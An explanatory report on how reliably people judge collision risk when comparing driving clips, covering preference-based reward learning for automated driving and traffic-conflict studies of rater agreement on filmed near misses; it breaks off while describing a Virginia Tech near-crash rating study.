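# How reliably people judge collision risk when they compare driving clips

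## What a comparison of two driving clips is meant to measure

Some automated-driving systems learn what counts as good driving partly from human opinion. A developer shows a person two short clips of a car moving through the same scene and asks which shows better driving. The developer uses many such answers to fit a formula that scores driving, then trains the system to raise its score. Because the formula affects how a real car drives in traffic, it matters whether the answers contain usable information about collision risk.

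Two clips each show a car passing a van parked at the kerb on a residential street. In clip A the car passes at 40 km/h. In clip B it slows to 20 km/h, passes the van and speeds up again. Nobody steps out from behind the van in either clip. A viewer has to say which clip is better.

Clip A is quicker and steadier, while clip B leaves room to stop for a child who might have been standing behind the van. No child was there in either clip, but suppose one had stepped into the car's path 12 metres ahead, and the car took one second to react and then braked at 7 metres per second squared. At clip B's 20 km/h, the car would stop after about 8 metres. At clip A's 40 km/h, it would need about 20 metres and would hit the child at roughly 38 km/h.

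The two cars follow the same line past the van but have different trajectories. A trajectory is a car's path over time, including its speed at each moment. A clip is a video or animation that shows one trajectory, and a rater is a person who compares or scores clips. A comparison query asks a rater to compare two trajectories through the same scene.

Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) recruited raters for *The Reasonable Crowd* through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, and required more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America. For *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs*, Pohl, Frauendorfer and colleagues (2026) showed survey participants short side-by-side videos of a simplified scene seen from above. *WOD-E2E*, by Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), describes how expert labellers for the robotaxi company Waymo score three possible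 five-second trajectories for the same moment from 0 (worst driving) to 10 (best). These scores also rank the trajectories.

### Why developers ask for comparisons

The formula that scores a trajectory is called a reward function, and many developers write one by hand. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), driving rewards typically encode progress toward the goal, lane keeping, collision avoidance and passenger comfort. It is difficult to weigh these objectives against each other, for example to decide how many seconds of delay are as bad as one hard stop. The same review warns that simple rewards can produce unintended behaviour, while rewards with many objectives are hard to tune. Some qualities cannot be captured in a formula. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*,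 give the examples of whether a lane change looks natural and whether a car yields at the right time.

Asking people for the numbers does not solve this problem. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* that people find it difficult to say how much reward an action or a trajectory deserves. A viewer may be sure that clip B is better than clip A but not know whether B deserves a 7 or an 8.

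Developers can also record people driving and infer what they value from these demonstrations. This works for ordinary traffic but works badly for the situations that matter most for safety, since no responsible developer would ask a driver to pass a van at 40 km/h while a child runs out. Helou and colleagues note that demonstrations are more realistic than simulated clips but harder to obtain for rare or dangerous scenes. Demonstrations also record habits, which may differ from what the driver would want from a machine. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) cites a suggestion by Basu and colleagues that people prefer an automated car to drive more timidly than they do.

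A comparison query avoids these problems. A simulator can build both trajectories, including one that ends in a crash, without putting anyone in danger, and the rater only has to pick one. Yang and colleagues add that many scenes have several feasible trajectories, so the open question is which is most appropriate. But each answer gives very little information, because the rater chooses a clip without saying how much better it is or why.

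A learning algorithm combines many votes into one reward function, often by adjusting how heavily the function weighs a fixed list of features, meaning measured properties of the trajectory. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) used seven:

- distance from the centre of the lane
- distance from the edge of the road
- alignment of the car with the road
- distance to other cars
- speed
- a preference for the right-hand lane
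- a penalty for driving backwards

The car follows the same line in clips A and B, so speed is the main feature on this list that differs. The list leaves out the chance that someone is standing behind the van. If raters choose B because of that chance, a function built on these features can only represent their choice as a preference for slower driving.

### Near misses, time to collision and collision risk

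Crash records would be the natural check on a rater's answer, but the US Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model Overview* describes crashes as infrequent and random, so that counting them is a slow way to discover that a junction needs fixing. Traffic engineers therefore also study conflicts, situations in which two road users will probably collide unless one of them takes evasive action by suddenly braking, steering or accelerating. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) treats near misses as the severe subset of conflicts. In a near miss, the road users don't touch, but a crash was close in time or space.

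To say how close, engineers need a scale. Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use a scale of danger*, proposed the time remaining until the two vehicles would collide. This is time to collision: the seconds left before two road users touch if both keep their present speed and course. For a car following another in the same lane, it is a simple division:

time to collision = gap between the bumpers ÷ closing speed

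If the rear car travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), the front car at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), and 10 metres separate them, the closing speed is 5 metres per second and the time to collision is 2 seconds. The measure is defined only while the gap is shrinking, so a car two metres behind a lorry and moving at the same speed has no time to collision. *hia-gat* (2026), a study of conflict prediction on freeways, computes it only for pairs that close faster than half a foot per second. Dividing the gap by the closing speed does not work for crossing and turning traffic, and Salah and colleagues describe a version that predicts the outlines of both road users and finds the earliest moment they overlap.

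The threshold for a near miss is a convention. Salah and colleagues give 1.5 seconds as a common threshold for time to collision. *AgentDrive* (2026), a dataset of simulated driving scenarios, sets its near-miss threshold at 1.0 second and its threshold for unsafe events at 0.5 seconds. An encounter with a minimum time to collision of 1.2 seconds is therefore severe by the common threshold but safe in *AgentDrive*.

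Time to collision also doesn't measure how severe a crash would be. A car 4 metres from a bumper and closing at 2 metres per second has 2 seconds left, as does a car approaching a stationary queue from 40 metres at 20 metres per second. The first crash would cause a dent, but the second could kill someone. Gettman and Head note in *Surrogate Safety Measures From Traffic Simulation Models*, a report for the Federal Highway Administration, that a lower value indicates a more probable collision but is not directly linked to its severity. A count of near misses is not a crash probability either. Salah and colleagues explain that to estimate one, analysts have to extrapolate statistically from the most extreme encounters to the point of contact.

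Collision risk combines the chance that a way of driving ends in a crash with the harm the crash would do, over all the ways the scene could have unfolded. In principle, one would calculate it by multiplying the probability of each possible course of events by the harm the trajectory would cause in it, then adding up the results. Suppose that on one pass in 10,000 a child steps out from behind the van at the distance given above. A car driven as in clip A would hit a child once in 10,000 passes, at 38 km/h, and a car driven as in clip B would hit none. Recordings of the other 9,999 passes driven as in clip A would look just like the one the rater saw.

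Neither clip contains a near miss or a pedestrian, so neither gives a time to collision between a car and a pedestrian. The clips still differ in collision risk. In *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) call collision risk a latent, future-oriented quantity, meaning that nobody can observe it directly in a moment of driving. They define it as the probability of a collision in the near future given the present situation. This definition omits harm, but it still makes risk a property of a range of possible futures, of which a clip shows one.

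### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how much raters agree with each other, and with themselves when they see the same pair again. Validity is how closely their ratings track what the developer wants to measure, here collision risk. Helou and colleagues measured agreement on a pair of clips as the difference between the two vote counts divided by the total number of votes, so an even split gives 0 and a unanimous vote gives 1.

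Suppose 14 raters watch the van clips and all choose clip A because the car in clip B slowed down for no reason they could see. A month later, they watch the pair again and all make the same choice. Their agreement is 1 and their reliability is perfect, even though they all chose the trajectory with the higher collision risk.

Adding raters averages out scattered errors but makes a mistake that most raters share more likely to decide the vote. If each rater has a 70% chance of picking the safer clip, and they err independently, a majority of 11 raters picks it about 92% of the time. If something in the clips misleads people, so that each has only a 30% chance, the majority picks it about 8% of the time. A developer cannot tell from a high agreement score which case applies.

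Testing validity requires a measure other than the votes, and work on driving preferences often has none. Helou and colleagues derived their ground-truth labels from the raters' own choices, which suits their aim of modelling what people find reasonable. They hold that there is no objectively best way to drive. *DriveJudge* (2026) likewise starts from the principle that a good driving metric should align with human preference, and counts a metric as correct on a pair when it gives the higher score to the trajectory that people preferred.

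*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) states that there is no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward function without already knowing the true utility function, which nobody knows for driving. Collision risk is somewhat easier to check because it is narrower. Stopping distances follow from physics, and records of crashes and conflicts give at least rough frequencies. A developer could use these to establish that clip B carries less risk than clip A without first defining good driving in every respect.

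### Three questions a rater may be answering

A rater who picks clip A may be answering a different question from the one the developer had in mind. If raters are choosing the drive they like, they may well pick clip A, since it wastes no time and a passenger would hardly notice the van. If they are choosing the drive that looks dangerous, some will feel uneasy about the speed in clip A, but others will see two uneventful drives or find only the braking in clip B alarming. To judge safety, raters need to choose the drive with the higher chance of a crash. On the assumptions above, that is clip A, regardless of how the rater feels while watching.

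Comfort and apparent danger can be poor guides to collision risk in other scenes too. A car following a lorry at 100 km/h with a 10-metre gap gives a steady, comfortable ride and looks calm from some camera angles, but it would cover that gap in under half a second if the lorry stopped instantly. Braking hard for a pedestrian who then stays on the kerb is uncomfortable and looks frightening, but it was the lower-risk choice given the information available to the car at the time.

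Real queries largely let raters decide what to judge. Pohl and colleagues encouraged participants to use their own judgement about which trajectory was preferable. Helou and colleagues asked participants to pick the video with more reasonable driving. *DriveCritic* (2025), which trains an AI model to reproduce human choices between trajectories, also uses the word "reasonable", and directs the model mainly to progress and lane keeping. Waymo's scale runs from worst to best driving. Under any of these instructions, a person could judge comfort, apparent danger, crash probability, or a mixture that changes from scene to scene.

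A developer can remove one ambiguity by asking raters about crashes directly. But raters still have only the clips to go on, so they may answer based on how dangerous the driving looked.

### Two rival hypotheses

According to the first hypothesis, raters perceive danger well enough to teach it. Most adults have years of experience on the road as drivers, cyclists or pedestrians, and many have learned to be wary of a parked van. Raters also only have to judge which of two traffic situations is more dangerous, which Li and colleagues argue is often easier than putting a calibrated probability on either. This argument only partly supports the hypothesis, because Li and colleagues draw their comparisons from driving data, including records of which events ended in a crash or close to one. Raters watching two clips have no such records, and they may still judge poorly even if comparing is easier.

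The rival hypothesis is that raters mainly reward smoothness and assertiveness. Smooth driving has few sudden changes of speed or direction. Assertive driving keeps up its speed and takes gaps where a more cautious driver would wait. Both are visible in a few seconds of video, but the benefit of caution usually isn't, because in most clips the feared event never happens. If so, raters see the slowing in clip B as hesitation. A car trained with a reward function based on such votes would learn to pass parked vans at 40 km/h, and the developer might take the raters' agreement as evidence that it had learned the right behavior.

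Many comparison queries cannot distinguish the two hypotheses. When one car drives into a parked vehicle and the other steers gently around it, a rater who perceives danger and a rater who values smoothness will vote the same way. A pair is informative when the smoother or bolder trajectory carries more collision risk. In the van scene, for example, raters should vote for clip B under the first hypothesis and clip A under the second. Which hypothesis holds may also depend on the kind of hazard. Raters could be dependable about a cyclist in plain view and still prefer the faster pass when the van might be hiding a child.

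## How comparisons are turned into a driving reward

Even if raters perceive collision risk perfectly, the reward function that an algorithm fits to their votes may not capture it. The function may have no term for what the raters noticed, or the clips they compared may have differed too little in risk.

### From ranking policies to comparing drives

The method comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. In *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (2012), Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues observed that many real problems have no such reward, or have one that designers made up because the algorithm requires it. They proposed learning from preferences instead, and their program learned to rank the actions available in a situation. In *APRIL* (2012), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag ranked whole policies, which are rules that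 map every situation to an action, and their program chose which comparisons the expert would make.

*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) came closest to the later driving work. An expert watched short runs of two policies from the same state and picked the better run. The program chose its queries to identify the policy the expert wanted with as few questions as possible.

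In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues applied active querying in a driving simulator. Their algorithm built new trajectories for each query, in scenes with other moving cars, and learned a reward function that a car could apply to scenes no rater had seen. In simulation, the algorithm approached the desired reward function faster than methods that did not choose their queries actively or did not build them from scratch. They then tested it on people. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) reports that the reward functions learned from the participants were similar, and that the best trajectories under those functions were almost indistinguishable. People may agree about driving, or the function may have had too few features to express how they differ.

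### A score built from four features

The reward function in this line of work is a weighted sum. For the simulated car it has four terms:

R = w₁ × lane keeping + w₂ × speed error + w₃ × heading + w₄ × closeness

The developer writes the features, and the raters' answers determine the weights. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, give the formulas, each averaged over the whole trajectory:

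- lane keeping: exp(−30d²), where d is the distance to the nearest lane centre
- speed error: (v − 1)², where v is the car's speed and 1 is the target speed
- heading: cos θ, where θ is the angle between the car and the road
- closeness: exp(−7x² − 3y²), where x and y are the sideways and lengthwise distances to the other car

Closeness is the only feature that concerns collisions. A sensible reward function penalizes it, and the size of the penalty is the collision weight.

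The closeness formula is a crude stand-in for collision risk because it gives ordinary overtaking almost as high a score as a crash. It equals 1 when the two cars overlap completely. Lane centres in the simulator are 0.17 units apart, as Katz and colleagues note, so a car driving directly alongside another in the next lane scores 0.82.

Averaging the feature over the clip makes this worse. The average is 0.82 for a car that stays alongside the other car for the whole clip, but only about 0.1 for one that overlaps the other car for a tenth of the clip and is far away the rest of the time, so the crash counts as the safer drive on this feature. The formula also doesn't include impact speed.

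The same problem arises with the parked van. If the van counts as the other car and both clips last equally long, the slower car, in clip B, spends more of its clip beside the van and gets the higher closeness score. The algorithm would then treat a vote for clip B as slight evidence that raters do not mind being close to other vehicles.

### Updating the weights after each answer

Raters make mistakes and change their minds, so the algorithm needs a preference model. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, use the common logistic one:

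P(rater picks A) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

The model predicts that a rater will pick trajectory A 50% of the time if the two trajectories have equal rewards, 73% if A's reward is 1 point higher, and 95% if it is 3 points higher. Other preference models assume that raters respond to regret or to their beliefs about what would happen next.

The algorithm keeps a probability for every possible list of weights. Researchers call this distribution a belief, and the algorithm updates it by Bayes' rule after each answer:

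new belief in w ∝ P(answer, given w) × old belief in w

The sign ∝ means "proportional to": the algorithm rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose clip A of the van scene scores 1 point higher than clip B on a speed feature, and the clips match on everything else. One candidate reward function gives speed a weight of +1, another gives it −1, and both start out equally likely. The probability of a vote for A is 73% under the +1 candidate and 27% under the −1 candidate. After one vote for A, the probability of the +1 candidate rises from 50% to 73%. Each further vote for A multiplies the odds in favor of the +1 candidate by about 2.7.

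If 14 raters all choose clip A, the odds in favor of A reach 1.2 million to one. The preference model treats errors as independent noise, so it cannot represent a mistake that all 14 share. As a result, the algorithm assigns a probability close to 1 to faster driving being better.

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change which trajectory has the higher reward, so Bıyık and Sadigh limit the length of the weight list (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) to at most 1. When they update the belief, they also replace the logistic curve with a simpler one that gives full credit to any candidate that favours the chosen clip, however narrowly.

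### Choosing the next query by volume removed

A random pair of clips often provides little information because the algorithm can already predict the answer. Sadigh and colleagues therefore choose the query expected to remove the most volume from the belief, which is the set of probabilities assigned to the candidate reward functions. After each answer, the algorithm multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of that answer if the candidate were correct. These multipliers are below 1, so the total probability falls, and the volume removed is the amount lost before rescaling.

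The algorithm does not know in advance which clip the rater will pick. In the version that Bıyık and Sadigh describe, it therefore looks at the answer that would remove less and makes that amount as large as possible:

choose the query that maximises min{ E[1 − P(A, given w)], E[1 − P(B, given w)] }

E is the average over the current belief. With two clips, the first average is the predicted share of votes for B and the second is the predicted share for A. The smaller share is at most 0.5, which it reaches when the predicted split is even.

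Choosing one query at a time in this way is not optimal, but it is guaranteed to need at most about three times as many queries as the best adaptive plan to remove at least 95% of the volume that plan would remove. This guarantee applies to the belief as a whole, so any particular weight, such as the collision weight, may remain imprecise.

### Asking ten questions at a time

In the driving simulator, a computer took 79 seconds to build each best query from scratch, while the rater waited. Bıyık and Sadigh instead generated 500,000 random pairs of trajectories in advance and picked queries from this pool in batches of ten.

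The ten most informative queries are often near-copies of one another, so a batch also has to be varied. Their most successful shortcut starts with the 200 most informative queries and repeatedly drops the less informative of the two most similar ones until ten remain. This cut the time to 5.5 seconds per query. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) later used a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that favours sets whose members differ, to choose batches. In tests with simulated raters, this method learned faster than the older shortcuts in four of five tasks, including driving.

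Bıyık and Sadigh also recruited ten people to answer 150 driving queries each. According to the 2024 paper, they instructed the participants to aim for safe and efficient driving. After about 70 queries, the learned reward function produced driving that the researchers considered safe and sensible. But in that demonstration they fixed the car's speed and let the algorithm optimise only the steering, so the result provides little evidence about whether the raters had taught the car to slow down for danger.

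Eight of the ten participants ended up with similar weights. Their typical weight on closeness was −0.7, compared with about −0.2 for the other two. One of these two preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road. The other mistook some collisions for near misses and thought them acceptable if the car kept its speed. That rater's weights partly reflect these mistakes, which the algorithm treated as a preference for risk because it cannot distinguish the two. Two people are too few to show how common such mistakes are.

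### Why the collision weight can stay undetermined

A vote between two clips can provide very little information about danger. In one example, the car in clip A drives faster than the car in clip B, and the difference in speed is worth 0.3 points of reward. The car in clip A also comes slightly closer to another vehicle, which raises its average closeness by 0.001. Everything else is equal.

With a collision weight of 5, the extra closeness lowers clip A's score by 5 × 0.001 = 0.005 points. Clip A still leads by 0.295, and the logistic model predicts that a rater picks it 57.3% of the time. With a collision weight of 50, the penalty is 0.05 and the lead is 0.25, so the prediction is 56.2%. Increasing the collision weight tenfold therefore lowers the predicted probability of choosing clip A by only about one percentage point.

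If an algorithm starts by treating the two weights as equally likely, a vote for A raises the probability of the lower weight only from 50% to 50.5%, and a vote for B lowers it only to 49.4%. Even if all the other weights were known, it would take roughly 12,000 such answers to reach odds of 20 to one. Each participant in Bıyık and Sadigh's study gave 150. With that study's simplified curve, a vote for A would not change the odds at all, because A scores higher under both weights.

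The cause is visible in the slope of the logistic curve. For small changes:

change in P(A) ≈ P(A) × P(B) × difference in closeness × change in weight

When the clips differ by 0.001 in closeness, changing the weight by 45 moves the prediction by at most about 1.1 percentage points, because P(A) × P(B) is never more than a quarter. If the clips do not differ in closeness, the vote gives no information about the collision weight. The studies above cap the length of the weight list at 1, so a weight of 50 could not occur on their scale, but the effect of the weight still depends on the difference in closeness in the same way.

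A reward function with the wrong collision weight can pass the usual test in simulation. In this test, researchers choose a set of true weights, simulate a rater who compares clips using them, and measure the alignment between the true and learned weights, where 1 is a perfect match. A function with weights of only 1 for speed and 5 for collisions has an alignment of 0.98 with one that has weights of 1 and 50, even though their collision weights differ by a factor of ten.

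The two functions still produce different driving. Suppose a car can pull into a gap, which gains it 1 point for speed but adds 0.1 to its closeness. With a collision weight of 5, the added closeness subtracts 0.5 points, so the car goes. With a weight of 50, it subtracts 5 points, so the car waits. The developer could not have used votes on pairs that differed by 0.001 to tell whether the car would go or wait.

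### Easier questions and information gain

Volume removal can favour such uninformative pairs. Bıyık and colleagues proved in 2019 that a query with two identical clips gets the highest possible score. Every candidate predicts an even split, so any answer removes half the volume, but it removes the same share from every candidate and so doesn't help distinguish between them. They concluded that the method had worked in practice only because the optimisation tended to stop at more useful queries before it found this one.

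They replaced volume removed with information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer, given w)]

H measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is high when the algorithm cannot predict the answer. The second term, which is subtracted, is high when even a rater with known weights would be unsure. Two identical clips score 1 − 1 = 0. For the best query, half the candidates predict a confident A from the rater and the other half predict a confident B.

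The table applies both measures to the example above. The speed difference is still worth 0.3 points, and the two collision weights start out equally likely.

| Difference in closeness | Votes for the faster clip, weight 5 | Votes for the faster clip, weight 50 | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 57.3% | 56.2% | 0.43 | 0.0001 bits |
| 0.1 | 45.0% | 0.9% | 0.23 | 0.24 bits |
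| 0.5 | 10.0% | almost 0% | 0.05 | 0.05 bits |

Volume removal ranks the first pair highest, although that pair is nearly useless for finding the collision weight. Information gain ranks the second pair highest. In the third pair, one clip is so much more dangerous that both weights predict a vote against it, so the expected answer is also little help in deciding how large the penalty should be. In the most useful pairs, the faster car comes noticeably closer, but not so close that the choice is obvious.

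Bıyık and colleagues asked 15 people 30 questions each in the driving simulator, with half chosen by each method and all in random order. The participants rated the information-gain questions as easier to answer and said less often that they couldn't tell the clips apart. They also preferred the driving that resulted from those questions.

In the formula, a question is easy when the preference model predicts little uncertainty in the rater's answer. The algorithm calculates that uncertainty from the difference in reward between the clips, without measuring whether people can see the difference that matters. The van clips could count as an easy question because they differ clearly in speed, even if most raters overlook the reason for slowing down. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is limited by how well it models the human.

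The algorithm also has a stopping rule. It assigns each question a penalty for demands such as the rater's time, and stops when no remaining question offers enough information to outweigh its penalty. This spares raters tedious work, but if the available clips hardly differ in closeness, the algorithm will stop while the collision weight is still uncertain.

### Asking raters for a reason

Another way to get more out of each query is to ask why the rater chose a clip. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), Basu, Singhal and Dragan followed each comparison with a question about which feature was most responsible for the preference. Their model of the answer resembles the logistic one:

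P(rater names feature f) ∝ exp(β × weight of f × size of the difference in f)

The number β measures how consistently people answer. At β = 0 they name features at random, and at higher values they more reliably name the feature that contributed most.

Ten students answered 20 queries of each kind. The researchers then showed them driving in ten new scenes, based on the two learned reward functions. The students chose the driving learned with the extra question 74% of the time.

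The extra question may also have made the comparisons more consistent. In a pilot with a few people, the estimated β for comparisons was 1.6 without feature questions and 5.65 with them. If one clip is better by 0.3 points, people would pick it 62% of the time at the lower value and 84% at the higher one. The researchers suggest that their algorithm may simply have chosen easier pairs, since it favoured clips that differed in only a few features.

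A stated reason also helps the algorithm learn little about the collision weight when the clips differ only slightly in closeness. In the example with a closeness difference of 0.001, and with the β = 2.5 that the researchers used in their simulations, the predicted chance that a rater names closeness rises only from 32% at a weight of 5 to 35% at a weight of 50. A rater who prefers the slower pass because a child might be behind the van also has no suitable feature to name.

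### What the query pool leaves raters to decide

Basu and colleagues prepared their clips differently from Bıyık and Sadigh. They first drew up 19 plausible reward functions and computed the best trajectory for each in 40 scenes. Pairing the trajectories from every two functions in each scene gives 6,840 pairs, which fits their stated pool of about 7,000 queries. Before building this pool, they removed candidate functions that rewarded the car for crashing.

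The filter saves raters from pointless questions, but it also means that the researchers had already settled part of the safety question. Raters decided how much speed, lane position and distance matter relative to one another, but they did not have to establish that crashing is bad, because none of the cars they compared had a reward function that favored collisions. If such a study ends with a car that avoids crashes, the filter is partly responsible. Katz and colleagues made a similar assumption by requiring every weight to be zero or positive and defining the features so that higher values were better, which meant that their raters could make collision avoidance unimportant but not undesirable.

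The alternative is to include crashes in the pool. The random trajectories in Bıyık and Sadigh's study included collisions, so raters could compare them with other outcomes, and one rater preferred colliding to leaving the road. But trajectories that are random or highly informative may not resemble real driving. Katz and colleagues show a query, chosen by information gain, in which the car repeatedly crashes into another vehicle in one trajectory, and leaves the road and drives backwards in the other. A rater's choice between the two helps estimate the reward weights, but it probably doesn't reveal how much clearance the rater would want at a normal junction.

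Katz and colleagues drew two lists of weights from the current belief and showed the best trajectory under each. They chose lists that were probable but far apart, so that the clips would look realistic and still differ. This makes the rater's task more natural, but it also tends to exclude crashes once the belief favours weights that avoid them. The exact size of the crash penalty must then be inferred from votes on smaller differences.

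### Learning a feature from the answers

All of these methods depend on a developer's choice of features. Katz and colleagues tried to reduce this dependence by adding a fifth feature to the four hand-written ones and training a small neural network to compute it from the votes. The network's inputs were the car's sideways position, heading, speed and distance to the other car.

Fifteen licensed drivers took part. Each answered 100 queries chosen by the algorithm, which were used to fit and select the networks, and then 75 standard queries, which were used as a test. For 14 of the 15 drivers, the extra feature improved predictions of their test answers by 2% to 21%. With the hand-written features alone, nearly all drivers' reward functions led to the same trajectory. The exception was a driver who had chosen so many clips of a car reversing that the resulting trajectory began with the car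 driving backwards. With the extra feature, the trajectories varied more, and all but one stayed on the road and avoided collisions.

The learned feature included a form of collision avoidance. For one driver, it fell near the other car and outside the lanes, and was highest just to the other car's left. But it could not distinguish being ahead of that car from being behind it, because the network received only the distance between them. The researchers added another input, the lengthwise distance between the cars divided by the difference in their speeds, which is closely related to time to collision. With this input, the same driver's feature was higher when the driver was in front. Other drivers' features did not change in the same way.

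A network can thus learn from votes some of what a developer forgot to write down, but only if its inputs contain the relevant information. No input describes a parked van or what might be behind it. The test measured how well the function predicted a driver's choices, so a function could score higher by reproducing a mistake the driver makes regularly.

### Extensions from 2023 to 2026

*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) describes a system that asks a person questions during the drive. The person chooses between two immediate actions, such as slowing down and moving left, and the system acts on the answer. It estimates how much having the answer would improve its next decision, and asks only when the expected improvement exceeds a threshold. On a simulated highway, it drove better than two simpler methods while asking fewer questions.

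This approach directs questions to when the answer affects what the car does, which the earlier methods do not guarantee. Myers and colleagues mention avoiding an accident as a reason to interrupt someone. But in their driving experiment, the candidate reward functions differed in preferred lane, speed range, acceleration and following distance. If none of the candidates represents a danger, that danger would not raise the estimated value of asking a question.

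Recent systems such as *DriveCritic* (2025) replace the short list of weights with a trained AI model, which can draw on more of the scene than four formulas do. The model still learns little about how to weigh a danger that hardly differs between the two clips. Human raters can be replaced too. Bıyık and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that the logistic model has also worked with answers from vision-language models, which process both images and text. This leaves open whether the vision-language model can detect the danger.

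The scores that Waymo's labellers give in *WOD-E2E* (2025) show how strongly they prefer one trajectory to another, as well as which one they prefer. But if two trajectories differ slightly in danger and both get an 8, the scores are no more useful than a split vote for working out how much weight the reward should give to collisions.

Comparisons drawn from driving data, like those of Li and colleagues (2026), do not depend on what a rater notices in a clip, but they require enough recorded crashes and near misses to compare.

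## Whether observers agree about the danger of filmed near misses

The best support for the hypothesis that raters perceive danger well comes from traffic research. Since the 1980s, researchers have filmed conflicts at real junctions, including some near misses, and asked people to rate how dangerous the conflicts were. Researchers can compare these ratings with speeds and distances measured from the same footage.

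### Experts and untrained raters

*Microscopic behaviour analysis using video recordings* (Yastremska-Kravchenko, 2025) discusses two Dutch studies, Kruysse (1991) and Kruysse and Wijlhuizen (1992). Kruysse asked people to rate the dangerousness of filmed conflicts on a scale, without training them. "Dangerousness" can cover several things, such as how close a crash was and how bad it would have been, but the raters applied the term reliably.

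Kruysse and Wijlhuizen then compared lay people with traffic engineers trained to evaluate and improve road safety. The engineers were no more reliable, and both groups seemed to use the same idea of danger. The engineers' ratings did not depend on the aspects of a conflict that they considered important. The ratings were also only weakly related to whether anyone had broken a traffic rule.

This helps developers, since members of the public cost less than engineers, but it also casts doubt on asking raters for their reasons. The feature questions that Basu and colleagues added to their comparisons only help if people can name what decided their choice, and the Dutch engineers apparently could not. Yastremska-Kravchenko reports that people usually decided early in a conflict, around the start of the evasive action. The researchers found it hard to link these opinions to speed, distance or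 the intensity of the evasive action.

In *The traffic conflict technique* (1984), two groups of observers rated the same filmed conflicts three times each. The correlations between observers, and between repeated ratings by the same observer, ranged from 0.82 to 0.99, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

In *Predicting perceived risk of traffic scenes using computer vision*, 1,378 people rated the risk in 100 dashcam images from German roads. The average ratings from one half of the raters almost perfectly matched those from the other half (split-half reliability 0.98). Individual raters may have agreed far less, because averaging over so many people removes most of their differences. If everyone had rated every image, a correlation of about 0.07 between any two people would have been enough to produce a reliability of 0.98.

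Some reports of agreement are weaker evidence than they look because the study method encouraged participants to agree. Yastremska-Kravchenko cites two studies that used the Delphi method, in which experts discuss their initial opinions and adjust them to reach a consensus.

### What makes a near miss look dangerous

*What constitutes traffic event severity in terms of human danger perception?* (Yastremska-Kravchenko, Laureshyn and colleagues, 2022) examines which measurements best explain people's judgements of danger. The researchers used 107 filmed encounters at junctions in five European countries, which they chose by hand to range from normal interactions to near misses. In each, a cyclist rode straight through on a green light while a motor vehicle turned across the cyclist's path.

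Eighteen people took part, eight of them traffic safety experts. Each received 60 random pairs of videos and picked the event in each pair that seemed more dangerous. They could watch the videos again or mark the two events as similar. The task is close to a comparison query, but the two videos showed different scenes.

The experts' answers did not differ significantly from the others'. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, was between 0.79 and 0.82.

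The researchers predicted the choices with a logistic model, similar to the preference models developers use to learn rewards. Its inputs were the differences between the two events in speed, distance and other measures, including T2. T2 is the time until the later of the two road users reaches the place where their paths cross, if both keep their speed and course. It equals time to collision when they are heading for a crash, but it also has a value when they are about to miss each other.

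When both events in a pair included evasive action, the most useful measure was T2 at the moment the action began. By itself, it predicted the raters' choices with a score of 84%, where guessing gives 50% and perfect prediction gives 100%. Adding the cyclist's Delta-V increased the score to 88%, and five further measures brought it to almost 92%. The score was about the same on the fifth of the data that the researchers had set aside for testing.

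Delta-V is the change in velocity a road user would undergo in a crash. It depends on mass as well as speed. If a 1,500 kg car hit a cyclist and bicycle with a combined weight of 90 kg, and they all moved on together, the cyclist's velocity would change by about 94% of the closing speed and the car's by about 6%.

The raters responded both to how close a crash came to happening and to how badly it would have hurt the cyclist. This is encouraging, because both are part of collision risk.

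The later stages of an event added little. When the researchers used moments such as the lowest T2 instead of the start of the evasive action, the score for the same pairs was about 87%. None of their final models included the time between one road user leaving the crossing point and the other arriving, which is perhaps the most literal measure of how narrow a miss was.

In *Evaluating the Relationship between Surrogate Safety Measures and Traffic Event Severity* (2023), researchers in India applied a similar method to six junctions without signals, where motorcycles, cars and auto rickshaws share the road. Five trained observers rated 1,141 interactions between two vehicles as low, medium or high risk. Their alpha was 0.82, which for five observers means an average correlation of roughly 0.48 between any two of them. Across all the interactions, distance was the strongest predictor of the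 ratings, followed by whether anyone took evasive action. For the 905 interactions with evasive action, measurements taken when that action began were again the strongest predictors.

But the researchers told the observers beforehand that the likelihood of a collision depends on how close the event comes to a crash and on what the vehicles do to avoid one. If a model shows that the observers' ratings depend on closeness and evasive action, that may partly reflect these instructions. Yastremska-Kravchenko and colleagues asked only which event seemed more dangerous, so their result is better evidence of what people notice without prompting.

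### What training changed at Virginia Tech

Raters who agree on average can still disagree about a single event. In *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity*, McClafferty and Walker (2024) measured such disagreement at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, using near misses from a study that had recorded more than 35 million miles of everyday driving in the United States. Three experienced raters independently scored each event from 1 (critical severity) to 4 (low severity). The raters could watch video of the road ahead and behind and of the driver's face and hands, and could consult charts of speed and acceleration.

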